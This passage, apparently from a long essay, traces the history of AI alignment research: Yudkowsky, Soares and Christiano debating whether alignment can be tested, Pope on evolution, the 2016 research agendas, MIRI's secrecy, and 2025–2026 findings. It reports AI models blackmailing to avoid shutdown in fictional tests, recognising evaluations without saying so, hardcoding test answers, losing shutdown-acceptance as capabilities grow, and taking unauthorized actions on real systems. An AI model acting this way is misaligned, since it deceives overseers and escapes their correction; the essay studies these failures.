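Now the AI goes into use and makes a million decisions. In 990,000 of them its situation resembles the tests. In the other 10,000 it has a real opportunity to escape human control, which it never had before, and it fails with some other probability q:

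expected failures = 990,000 × p + 10,000 × q

The tests limit the first term to about 990 failures. They put no limit on q, so the second term could be anything from 0 to 10,000. If the AI passed three million more tests of the original kind, the limit on the first term would fall to about one failure, but the second term would be just as uncertain.

Testers can try to measure q by staging opportunities to escape, but this works only if the AI treats a staged opportunity as it would a real one. If it can tell them apart, the testers learn about p instead.

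None of this shows that q is high. Someone who thinks p and q have a common cause, such as a stable disposition to be honest, can reasonably take a low p as evidence of a low q. The disagreement is largely about whether training produces such dispositions.

### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky set out his reasons for expecting the worst in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list from June 2022 that MIRI later published in edited form. He accepts that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but argues that they have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if misaligned. He thinks that if people had unlimited retries, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

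Developers can't train an AI by letting it make deadly mistakes and correcting it. They have to train it under safe conditions and count on its good behavior extending to dangerous ones. To be useful enough to matter, the AI also needs abilities that reach well beyond its training, because developers can't let it fail a million times at something like building nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expects that its good behavior won't extend as far as its abilities.

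One of his reasons, which he gave Steinhardt and Amodei in 2013, is that experience corrects false beliefs but does not correct a goal that goes wrong only outside training. He also thinks that competent reasoning has a fairly simple core that many kinds of training will produce, and that alignment has no such core.

Yudkowsky argues that testing doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its answers to deceive the testers, including about how much it understands. He roughly guesses that if deliberate deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after deception does. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones, recreate them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on an actual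 superintelligence.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that at some point an AI will start to work very well in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will fail at the same time. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and it doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution, including Yudkowsky's example of contraception. He stresses that even after humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not start eating for the sake of their genes.

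Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company, OpenMind. It trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff wonder what MIRI was worried about. Then the systems' abilities grow rapidly. They keep what they learned about judging evidence accurately, because that is useful for any goal, but they lose their willingness to let people shut them down, since it would get in the way of almost any goal.

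Soares knew that this sounded unfalsifiable, so he named in advance some things he would not count as good news, such as a language model that does as well on moral questions as on others. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might certain advances in ability that passed without a left turn, though he couldn't say which. He admitted that people who were skeptical in 2022 would probably remain so until it was too late. Yudkowsky expressed a similar worry in an undated exchange on Arbital, a website that explained alignment research. He told someone who favored machine learning that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage".

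A person who holds this belief can see experiments succeed for years without changing their approach. That isn't necessarily irrational, since the belief predicts those successes, but it leaves other people with very little they can check.

The belief also doesn't necessarily lead to theoretical work. Soares came closest to arguing directly for putting theory first when he wrote that people probably have to master general intelligence before they have spent much time working with it. But a theorem about an idealized agent also has to carry over to a real AI, and nobody can test that in advance either. By 2022 neither he nor Yudkowsky was asking for proof. Yudkowsky said he would accept any method that gave a powerful AI less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people, and Soares called the pursuit of provable guarantees "silly". In a follow-up, Soares reviewed current research proposals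 to explain why he thought the field was neglecting the problem. The same belief can also lead people to give up on technical work and campaign for a halt, as MIRI did.

### Christiano's case for learning along the way

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts much of the argument. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and that AIs with a wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He writes that for some of the biggest questions, people will be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning" instead of experiments.

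Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often slides from saying that the first critical try has to succeed to saying that nobody can learn anything about alignment before it. He thinks researchers can learn a lot by studying small-scale models of alignment failures and working toward interpretability goals they haven't reached.

He also denies that developers have to make the leap Yudkowsky describes, in which they align a weak system and then hope the alignment survives in a far stronger one. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI would require this, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. In the numerical example, they would replace the single jump from p to q with many small steps and run new tests at each.

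Christiano also argues that an AI can't easily hide its abilities until it is ready to attack, because training constantly rewards impressive work and selects against systems that hold back. He says that by the time an AI can design nanotechnology, people will have seen other AIs do things nearly as impressive. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

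He answers Yudkowsky's guess that deception will keep half the problems hidden by arguing that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can study the rest. He concludes that the hidden problems make little difference to the overall odds.

Christiano's argument is strongest about abilities. Training that rewards impressive work will reveal an AI's skills, but as he had already granted, an AI could show everything it can do and still conceal what it wants. Gradual progress guarantees some warning that AI is becoming powerful, but whether it also gives warning of bad motives depends on how well people can detect them.

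### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Yudkowsky calls evolution the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Christiano thinks animal breeding would be a better comparison, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behavior. He adds that if the smartest friendly humans carefully kept the breeding program running, it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

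Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity rose suddenly because culture overcame a limit of evolution. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned as well. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't throw away the results of billions of learning steps, so Pope thinks AI has no comparable source of sudden progress.

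He also objects to the contraception example. Each person's brain learns values afresh in their own environment, so modern humans did not learn theirs in the ancestral environment and carry them into a new one. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs than like one AI before and after release.

Pope still considers rapid progress possible if AI systems take over AI research or gather their own training data. He regards the second as riskier because it could gradually shift a system's values away from ours. To show why he expects alignment to survive, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and predicts that none of the advances would ruin any of the techniques. He suggests testing randomly chosen pairs. His prediction is easier to check than Soares's, but most of the advances made training the same kind of model cheaper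 or more effective, whereas Soares was worried about an AI that starts doing new kinds of things.

The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and it drew several replies. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of the essay's evolutionary history misleading, particularly the claim that other animals' learning dies with them. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. A commenter pointed out that humans made a second leap when they took up farming, long after culture began, which Pope's mechanism doesn't obviously explain.

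Pope has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because a single case with an unusual cause is poor evidence for a general law. But Yudkowsky's point about errors that training never reveals doesn't depend on evolution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they have different expectations about how much AI will act on its own or under supervision, and he is mostly pessimistic.

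### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested how far alignment training carries over in language models. Their results concern today's models, not superintelligence. They are evidence about whether the belief was right, but not about whether it influenced anyone in 2013.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments. Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Across three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the bad behavior. Although this training closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics, it fell to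 about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

In a very different kind of training data, a person faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the AI answers in line with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data had the same effect as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model did better on a separate audit covering many kinds of misconduct. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Good behavior learned from conversations can therefore carry over to situations where the AI acts on its own.

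The same experiments also produced something like OpenMind's mistake. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so anyone who looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they were trained on beforehand. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that good behavior in training is compatible with more than one set of goals. It also suggests that developers have some influence over which goals a model acquires.

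A study using AI agents as researchers comes a little closer to testing Soares's claim about what happens when a system becomes more capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each, which fits Christiano's prediction that AI would help with alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. But 4.7 times is a modest increase in size, and the agents worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

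In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less encouraging overall. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The advice data may therefore be a particularly successful case.

There is also direct evidence that models can recognize tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of its internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings. Recognizing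 a test does not mean that a model behaves better because of it, but an audit that relied on the model's written answers would have missed the recognition.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools for examining a model's internals may make up for this if they improve quickly enough.

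AI systems have failed outside fictional scenarios, and people have been able to respond. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems or the live internet during security testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in reports on its models. As Christiano would expect, earlier assessments had provided a correct warning, but it was not enough to prevent the incidents.

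Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, and wrote that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Others who work on today's models do not expect success with them to settle whether future models can be aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't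 really superhuman yet.

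## The competing research agendas of 2016

In 2016, people who disagreed about how much they could learn from existing systems published three research agendas within six months. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published one in June, MIRI published another in July, and Christiano published the last in November. Agendas are good evidence of what researchers thought they could study, but weaker evidence of what they went on to do.

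The three agendas did not come from rival camps. Christiano co-wrote the first, suggested many of the problems in the second and wrote the third alone. Amodei and Steinhardt, who had questioned Yudkowsky in October 2013, also co-wrote the first, and MIRI thanked both for discussing its own agenda.

### Five problems ready for experiments

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office:

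- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** The robot gets its reward for seeing no messes, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** Nobody has time to inspect every job, so the robot has to learn from cheap signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.
- **Safe exploration:** While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
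- **Distributional shift:** The robot learned its job in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on systems like those of 2016, which learned from rewards or labeled examples, though it said other kinds of AI would probably have similar problems. It proposed experiments for all five problems it described. To study oversight, researchers could show a program its reward in only 10% of its attempts to balance a pole, see whether it still learned nearly as fast, and then move on to Atari games. To study distributional shift, they could train a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and test it on noisy or accented speech. The recognizer could transcribe the new speech poorly as long as it indicated when it was probably wrong.

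*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) argued that talk of superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei thought that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve today's problems. Because MIRI did not know what future AI would look like, it had looked for problems that any design would have. Amodei and his co-authors instead looked for problems that current systems already had, or soon would, and that seemed likely to get worse.

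"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that side effects are much more likely in complex environments, and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. It suggests that this "may explain why these problems have received so little study". This is the access explanation, written down in 2016 rather than recalled later, though it is still a guess about other people's reasons.

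The paper is also evidence against a simple version of the maximizer explanation. It defines a wrong objective as one that leads to harm when a system maximizes it, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". So the most experimental of the three agendas used much the same picture of AI as a maximizer that Turner blames for leading people into theory.

### Eight problems for a more capable learner

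In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of the next year on machine learning. It remained agnostic about whether general AI would resemble the systems of the day, but after the progress in deep learning it believed the possibility was worth studying separately.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight problems. Three were about keeping people involved: building an AI that notices when its training examples leave a case undecided, one that reliably imitates a person, and one whose actions a supervisor can assess. The other five were about AI that acts more independently. Such an AI would need to pursue goals in the world and not just in its sensor readings, avoid strange edge cases, limit its side effects, stop when it has done a job well enough, and have no incentive to deceive people or seize resources.

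MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which introduced the agenda, illustrates two of its topics with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity asks its owner whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts assumes they are not.

Taylor and her co-authors assumed systems that used algorithms similar to modern machine learning but were far more capable than any that existed. They ruled out solutions that would work only as long as the AI failed to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They wanted guarantees such as "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. No experiment on a 2016 network could establish such a guarantee for a much more capable system, so most of the proposed work was mathematical.

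One example is "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a program keeps every hypothesis that fits its data, answers only if they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. If one of the hypotheses is correct, researchers can prove that the program will ask only a limited number of questions and make no critical errors. But efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and Taylor and colleagues suggested extending the method to neural networks. They also proposed some experiments, including Atari-like games with deliberate glitches, to test whether a program could score well without exploiting them.

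MIRI said the new agenda would help most if advanced AI was fairly near and developed from the methods of the time. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a set of slides by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from August 2016, listed the same assumptions. MIRI also expected the work to be easier to share with machine learning researchers than its work on logic or game theory.

Three MIRI researchers had agreed to assume that something like deep learning would succeed, yet they still chose mostly theoretical work. The paradigm explanation does not easily account for this choice.

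### The vase and the house

Both papers ask how to stop an AI from doing needless damage on the way to its goal, and both consider a score of roughly this form:

score = reward for the task − weight × difference between the world if the AI acts and the world if it does nothing

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds and breaks a vase, while the detour takes six. Under these rules, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot breaks the vase. If it also loses 3 points for each object it disturbs besides the box, the direct route scores only 3 and the robot takes the detour. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, which helps because nobody could list everything in an office that a robot might break.

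Amodei and colleagues mostly discuss how hard it is to define how much a robot has changed a room. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, the robot will try to stop anyone else from changing the room. Comparing the room with one where the robot stood still avoids this, but standing still may be harmful if the robot is holding something heavy. The result also depends on how the robot represents the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

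"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing a robot's ability to influence its surroundings, measured in bits of control. A button that cuts the power to a million homes would count as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase so that it no longer has the option of smashing it later.

Taylor and colleagues find a different flaw in a similar penalty, which can reward an AI for preventing the benefits of its own work. In their example, an AI builds a house for a homeless family. Suppose the finished house is worth 100 points, the construction changes the world by 20 points, and the family's new life changes it by another 30. The AI scores 100 − 50 = 50 if the family moves in, but 100 − 20 = 80 if it keeps them out.

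Their proposed remedy uses a model of cause and effect. The AI would lose points for tearing down the neighbors' houses to get materials, but not for effects of the finished house, such as the family's better life. They admit that this distinction is imperfect. The AI would lose no points if the finished house collapsed because it was badly built, but it would lose points for paying for materials, since that is not an effect of the finished house. The AI would therefore also have to ask people about some effects.

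A researcher who followed Amodei and colleagues would start by programming a small simulated room with a block to move and many vases, arranged differently in every trial so that the agent couldn't memorize the layout. The researcher would train the agent with a penalty and count the broken vases. If the penalty worked, the researcher would move on to real environments and new tasks.

A researcher who followed Taylor and colleagues would try to define a follow-on effect precisely and look for cases where an AI could satisfy the definition and still do harm. Christiano's post does not discuss side effects separately. A researcher who followed it would take existing reinforcement learning as given and try to describe, in enough detail to program, a way to train an AI to do what its users want.

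Each approach could miss what another would find. The vase experiment would not reveal the problem with the house, because moving a block has no later benefits that the agent could prevent. A good definition of a follow-on effect would not show whether a network can learn to recognize one in a cluttered room. The theorists did consider experiments. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, records that participants in a colloquium series discussed both a test environment for low-impact agents and MIRI's forthcoming agenda.

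### Christiano's two targets

Christiano's November 2016 post is about AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, most likely with reinforcement learning. He treats alignment as one large problem, which is that nobody knew how to use such methods to carry out people's wishes instead of maximizing something easy to measure.

He gave the example of an automated organization that maximizes profit. While it is weak, the law can restrain it and its shareholders can keep what it earns. If it became powerful enough, it might manipulate people and influence government policy, and nobody would know how to make it represent the shareholders' interests. People could agree to use only restricted systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

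Christiano disputed the view that nobody can do useful work before knowing what powerful AI will look like. In 2011 and 2013, Amodei and Karnofsky had made similar arguments for waiting. Christiano replied that if people might build general AI with known methods, they might already know what it will look like. He also argued that existing ideas about alignment depended very little on details such as the design of the network. He expected that having the AI would make researchers more efficient, perhaps several times more, but would not lead them to understand the problem if they had no idea how to proceed before.

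He also put a limit on the cost of ignorance. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on which design wins, and the likeliest design has a 50% chance. Researchers who bet on it have an even chance of doing the right work, so knowing the winner in advance would at most double their expected progress. In general,

maximum speedup from knowing the design = 1 / probability of the likeliest design

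This would not have reassured the commenter who in 2013 imagined ten billion equally plausible models of AI, because the limit would then be ten billion. Christiano thought that only large-scale design choices were likely to matter, and that there were far fewer of those.

His reply directly challenges the access explanation, but later evidence is mixed. The learning methods he discussed existed in 2016, and researchers used them the next year to develop training on human preferences. But nobody could have learned from small models alone what Askell and colleagues later found about prompting large ones.

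He also argued against the view, which he associated especially with MIRI, that nobody could align prosaic AI and that people first needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every method anyone might try, and he knew of no argument that came close to doing so. If the pessimists were right, he thought it was important to find out, because the world would then be unable to catch up on alignment after building prosaic AI and would have to rely on coordination. Strong evidence for their view might also persuade AI researchers to change course.

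Research on prosaic alignment could therefore be worthwhile even if it failed. But a few years without a solution would be only weak evidence that none exists, so the work might well produce neither a method nor a convincing proof of impossibility. Ngo's *What just happened?* suggests that Christiano was trying to find a middle ground between two positions that both led people to build general AI themselves.

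Christiano could make his case without believing that neural networks would lead to general AI. He put the chance of prosaic general AI at more than 10%, and thought that alignment work might be ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years, when existing methods were also much more likely to produce it. Someone at MIRI who was agnostic about methods could have accepted all of this.

Although Christiano had co-written the June paper, he was not calling for immediate experiments either. He wrote that researchers would need good ideas "before you even knew what experiments to run". A test with vases covers only part of the problem, and he was looking for an approach to all of it. A researcher could therefore choose to work on neural networks and still begin with concepts.

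### From the cleaning robot to language models

Game-playing programs were already reward hacking in 2016, winning by exploiting glitches. A 2017 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, described the behavior as "not uncommon" among agents trained with reinforcement learning. It has since appeared in language models. Turner's follow-up essay on the models of 2025 describes some that hardcode the answers to software tests.

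This is reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues defined it, whether or not such models want reward for its own sake, because the definition only requires a solution to satisfy the formal objective while defeating the designer's intent. They were especially worried about agents tampering with the mechanism that produces their reward. Such tampering seems to be much rarer, since Claude seldom rewrote its own reward function even when Anthropic tried to lead it to do so.

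Some of the proposed remedies have also met the difficulties their authors expected. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting weaknesses as trip wires to catch a misbehaving agent, but warned that a capable one might recognize them. In 2026, researchers found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized a test without saying so. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward from limited feedback. The later method of learning from human preferences works similarly.

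Side effects are harder to trace because people rarely call them that. When Anthropic examined the unauthorized actions of its models in the summer of 2026, it found that one cause was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to the vase problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for aspects that the original categories do not adequately cover.

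### Why MIRI's machine learning agenda lapsed

In August 2016, MIRI (2016) assigned five researchers to the new agenda and expected "modest progress". Two categories, error tolerance and value specification, cover most of this work. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that MIRI had predicted a 3 out of 5 in both for 2016. It gave itself a 1 for error tolerance and a 2 for value specification, compared with a 5 for its work on logical uncertainty and related problems. For 2017, it predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification.

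Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left by the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Later that year, *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) placed most of the agenda under a new heading, "robust delegation". MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) said the problems were still highly important but had proved "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research.

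Taylor, who had led the project, gave a fuller and more personal explanation in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*. Her main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, whereas there was a strong intuition that her colleagues' problems in agent foundations had solutions. For some of her problems, it wasn't clear what a solution would look like. For example, nobody knew whether the problem of giving an AI goals in the outside world had a recognizable mathematical statement.

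She also acknowledged that she strongly preferred theory, and said the problems had turned out not to suit a purely theoretical approach. She kept finding other work that felt better, including a major paper on logical uncertainty. Although she was officially in charge of the agenda, she mostly did other things, which she said made the official story "somewhat misleading". MIRI had announced that it would spend about half its time on machine learning. Given her account, its announcements are better evidence of its intentions than of the work it did.

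The timing makes Taylor's explanation more convincing. The agenda was meant for a future in which general AI arrived fairly soon and resembled existing machine learning. By 2017 MIRI considered that future more likely than before, yet it did less work on the agenda. A shortage of problems that suited its mathematicians can explain this, which doubts about neural networks cannot. MIRI was also starting engineering-heavy research and hiring programmers to test ideas about machine learning, so the institute as a whole was not opposed to experiments.

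### Was the field still theory-first?

By mid-2016, the claim that AI safety research was theoretical was no longer true of the whole field. In June, more than six years before ChatGPT, researchers at leading AI companies and universities published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which listed experiments that a graduate student could start immediately. The paper contained no new experimental results, however, and the other two agendas consisted mostly of problems that researchers would have to think through before they could run experiments.

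The claim that AI safety research began with theory is partly true of the years before 2016. Amodei and colleagues wrote that work on reward hacking had been predominantly theoretical, and that MIRI had studied safety "at a more philosophical level" without focusing much on modern machine learning. But they found a sizable literature on safe exploration, including work with simulated Mars rovers and competitions for autonomous helicopters. Engineers had been studying accidents their machines could already have, while mostly theorists had worked on problems that seemed to require much more capable AI.

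## What organizations did: secrecy, hiring and grants

An organization's actions can contradict its statements, as MIRI's neglect of its machine learning agenda shows. Actions are especially useful for testing the caution explanation, because a researcher who drops an idea for fear of speeding up AI has little reason to write about it, while secrecy rules, job openings and grants still leave a record.

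### The argument for holding back

Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and alignment will take 25 years to solve, so the solution will come five years late. A researcher finds a result that helps with both alignment and building AI. If the researcher publishes it, other people build on it and alignment takes three years less, but AI also arrives two years sooner. The solution is then four years late. If the researcher shares it only with a small group, it saves just two years, but AI arrives no sooner, and the solution is three years late. In general,

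gain from publishing = years saved on alignment − years by which AI arrives sooner

and secrecy is better whenever a private result saves more than that.

This argument applies to any result that helps people build AI. It favors theory over experiments only if experiments would speed up AI development more than theorems would. That is plausible, since a company can immediately use a better way of training networks, and no company was using MIRI's theorems. But the worry Muehlhauser expressed in October 2013 was about theory.

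### Engineers for a new kind of AI

MIRI began its engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In 2015 it had discussed running several lines of research at once, but it was waiting until it could support a larger team, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares explained that the programme grew out of ideas he, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had developed. Fallenstein had started a forerunner about three years earlier.

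One of MIRI's aims was to find new foundations for optimization, the search for whatever scores best, as an alternative to gradient descent. The new methods had to be as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand and direct, but they could be slower. The staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to formal logic. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be able to sort cat pictures any time soon. MIRI had little interest in making existing systems more robust, because it thought an advanced AI built on the same principles would still be too opaque to align. This work follows the reasoning in the ground-up explanation, although it dates from several years after the turn to mathematics.

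The programme also widened the range of people who could contribute to MIRI's research. Soares wrote that previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed it up, but that good engineers now could too, even without a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by November 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives the total as three, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and a revised forecast of six to eight by the end of 2019.

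MIRI therefore took up experiments once it had something it wanted to build and enough money to pay people to build it. If the access explanation were right, MIRI would have been waiting for better AI systems, but its engineers wrote their own software and paid little attention to neural networks. MIRI also didn't change its picture of AI first. Soares still expected advanced AI to bring enormous forces of optimization into the world, which people would have to aim precisely. That picture evidently didn't commit MIRI to working only with theorems.

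### Private by default

In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them. One of several reasons was fear of speeding up AI.

Soares used two analogies to explain the fear. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through each step of a calculation, so the user knows how large the error can be. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery of that kind. A discovery like probability theory might not be safe to publish, because although the theory cannot recognize a cat by itself, it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which sort of discovery it would make, and thought it might take five or ten years to see where an idea led.

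Soares acknowledged that the danger depended on how near general AI was. If deep learning was about to produce it, MIRI's ideas would probably come too late to affect how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if general AI was near.

The other reasons had more to do with productivity. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might help someone build AI. They reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the conversation private. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that half-finished thoughts would help them much. He compared MIRI's research to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

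Sabien later attributed MIRI's secrecy policy to fear of speeding up AI, but MIRI also expected secrecy to make its own research faster.

The caution explanation has some support from Soares, who thought the ideas researchers had been avoiding might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. If so, caution was already influencing what they studied before the policy existed. But MIRI responded by doing the work in private instead of switching to safer mathematics. It was trying to invent an alternative to gradient descent, and success might have sped up AI far more than studying an image classifier built by others. Caution clearly affected what MIRI published, but there is much less evidence that it determined the method.

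### Was MIRI cautious before 2018?

A policy from 2018 can't explain a choice from 2013, so the caution explanation needs earlier evidence. Some comes from Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quoted in the update. She recalled that MIRI had checked "paranoidly" that logical induction, the method for handling logical uncertainty it published in 2016, was not dangerous before releasing it. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, a theory of how to choose when others may be able to predict the choice. Yudkowsky published a paper on that theory in 2010, so this kind of caution is older than the agent foundations programme. But both cases involve completed theory that MIRI hesitated to release, not experiments it decided against.

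In an undated forum exchange from after the institute changed its name in 2013, a reader who had just given MIRI five dollars regretted that it considered so much of its research too dangerous to describe. Someone who seems to have been speaking for MIRI answered that it was not "a lot", that no present knowledge was imminently dangerous, and that MIRI withheld research to build a long-term lead for Friendly AI over other projects. Later in the thread, the reader was told that danger was almost never the obstacle and that writing things up was simply hard. Another participant doubted that the plan could work, arguing that an organization can hide a few trade secrets but not a large body of knowledge that it is still developing.

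MIRI was fairly open in 2013, when it posted a draft result online and held workshops for outside mathematicians. An institute that had chosen mathematics mainly to keep dangerous ideas from spreading would have had little reason to recruit outsiders to work on them. Soares later explained that MIRI had not made secrecy the rule years earlier because it would have lost feedback and found it harder to attract researchers and donors. By 2018 it had more money and no longer saw outreach as its main strength. MIRI probably did fear spreading dangerous ideas in 2013, but it gave other needs priority.

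### Working under the policy

MIRI's internal secrecy began before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, who had led the machine learning agenda, experienced it before she left in 2017. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor (2021) recalled that people constantly encouraged her to consider the harm she might do by publishing anything about AI, even a forecast of when it would arrive, but never the harm of concealing it. MIRI kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their work, because the question would force anyone with a secret project to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to go to Soares, who would connect people working on similar things.

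Taylor thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of reasonable progress, and that this was a losing strategy if safety research had to outpace the rest of AI. She also complained that nobody could judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the relevant information was secret too. Her account is mainly about the strain of working there, and secrecy is only part of it.

Soares replied to an earlier post by Taylor that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them but had misunderstood some of the conversations. He later gave a different account of the rule about asking colleagues, in which several researchers had wanted to do closed research and had argued at length about what each project could conceal, including who was working on it. He remembered telling them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they would stop arguing and return to their research. Taylor specifically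 remembered hearing the rule from her superiors at a meeting and objecting to it. She acknowledged that MIRI might then have changed it.

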